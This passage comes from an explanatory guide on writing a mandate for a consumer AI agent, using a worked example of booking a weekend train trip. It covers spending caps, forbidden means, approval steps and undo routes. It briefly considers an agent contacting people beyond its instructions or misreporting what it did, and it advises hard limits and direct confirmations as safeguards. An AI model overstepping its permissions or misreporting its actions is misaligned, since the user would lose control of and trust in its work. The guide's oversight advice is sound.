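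### A mandate for one errand

Ana decides to take the small step and spend a night in the new city. The errand is cheap and she can describe it completely, so it suits an agent. She writes this mandate:

| Part | What Ana writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Book a train there on Saturday morning, a quiet room for one night, and a train that gets me home by 6 p.m. on Sunday. I make my father's supper that evening, so don't choose a tight connection. I haven't decided about the job. |
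| Spending limit | £180 in total, from the prepaid card. No subscriptions, memberships or insurance. |
| Forbidden means | Don't use anyone else's account, change anyone else's booking or get round a website's restrictions. Don't contact either employer, my father or my brother. |
| Actions needing approval | Ask before buying anything that I can't cancel for a full refund, and before giving anyone information about my father. Show me the two best options you rejected, and tell me if your maker earns anything from the one you chose. If I don't reply, don't book. |
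| How to undo it | Use my email address for every booking and list the cancellation deadlines. If I write "stop", cancel everything you can. Your access to the card and my calendar ends on Sunday night. |

The line about supper gives the agent a fact it couldn't find in a timetable. Without it, the agent would treat a connection with four minutes to spare like any other. The instruction about silence matters because a person who is too busy to reply hasn't agreed to anything.

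Some of these limits hold whatever the agent does, and others work only if it follows instructions. A prepaid card with £180 on it can't pay for a £300 room, but if the agent can open Ana's email, only its instructions stop it from contacting her brother. She therefore lets it read her calendar but not her inbox or contacts. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), an ICO official warns that an agent's permissions to use data can change as it works, so Ana checks them again before the trip. Confirmations go straight to her, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did. One of Wheeler's participants similarly wanted an agent that cancelled subscriptions to "show me proof that it did".

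She tests the mandate by asking the agent to plan the trip without buying anything. It proposes a train that arrives at 5.52 p.m. on Sunday, which satisfies her limit of "home by 6 p.m." as written. But she meant her father's home, which is twenty minutes from the station by bus, so she changes the limit to "at the station by 5.15". Writing and correcting the mandate takes her about a quarter of an hour, roughly as long as booking the trip herself would have taken, so she saves time only if she uses it again.
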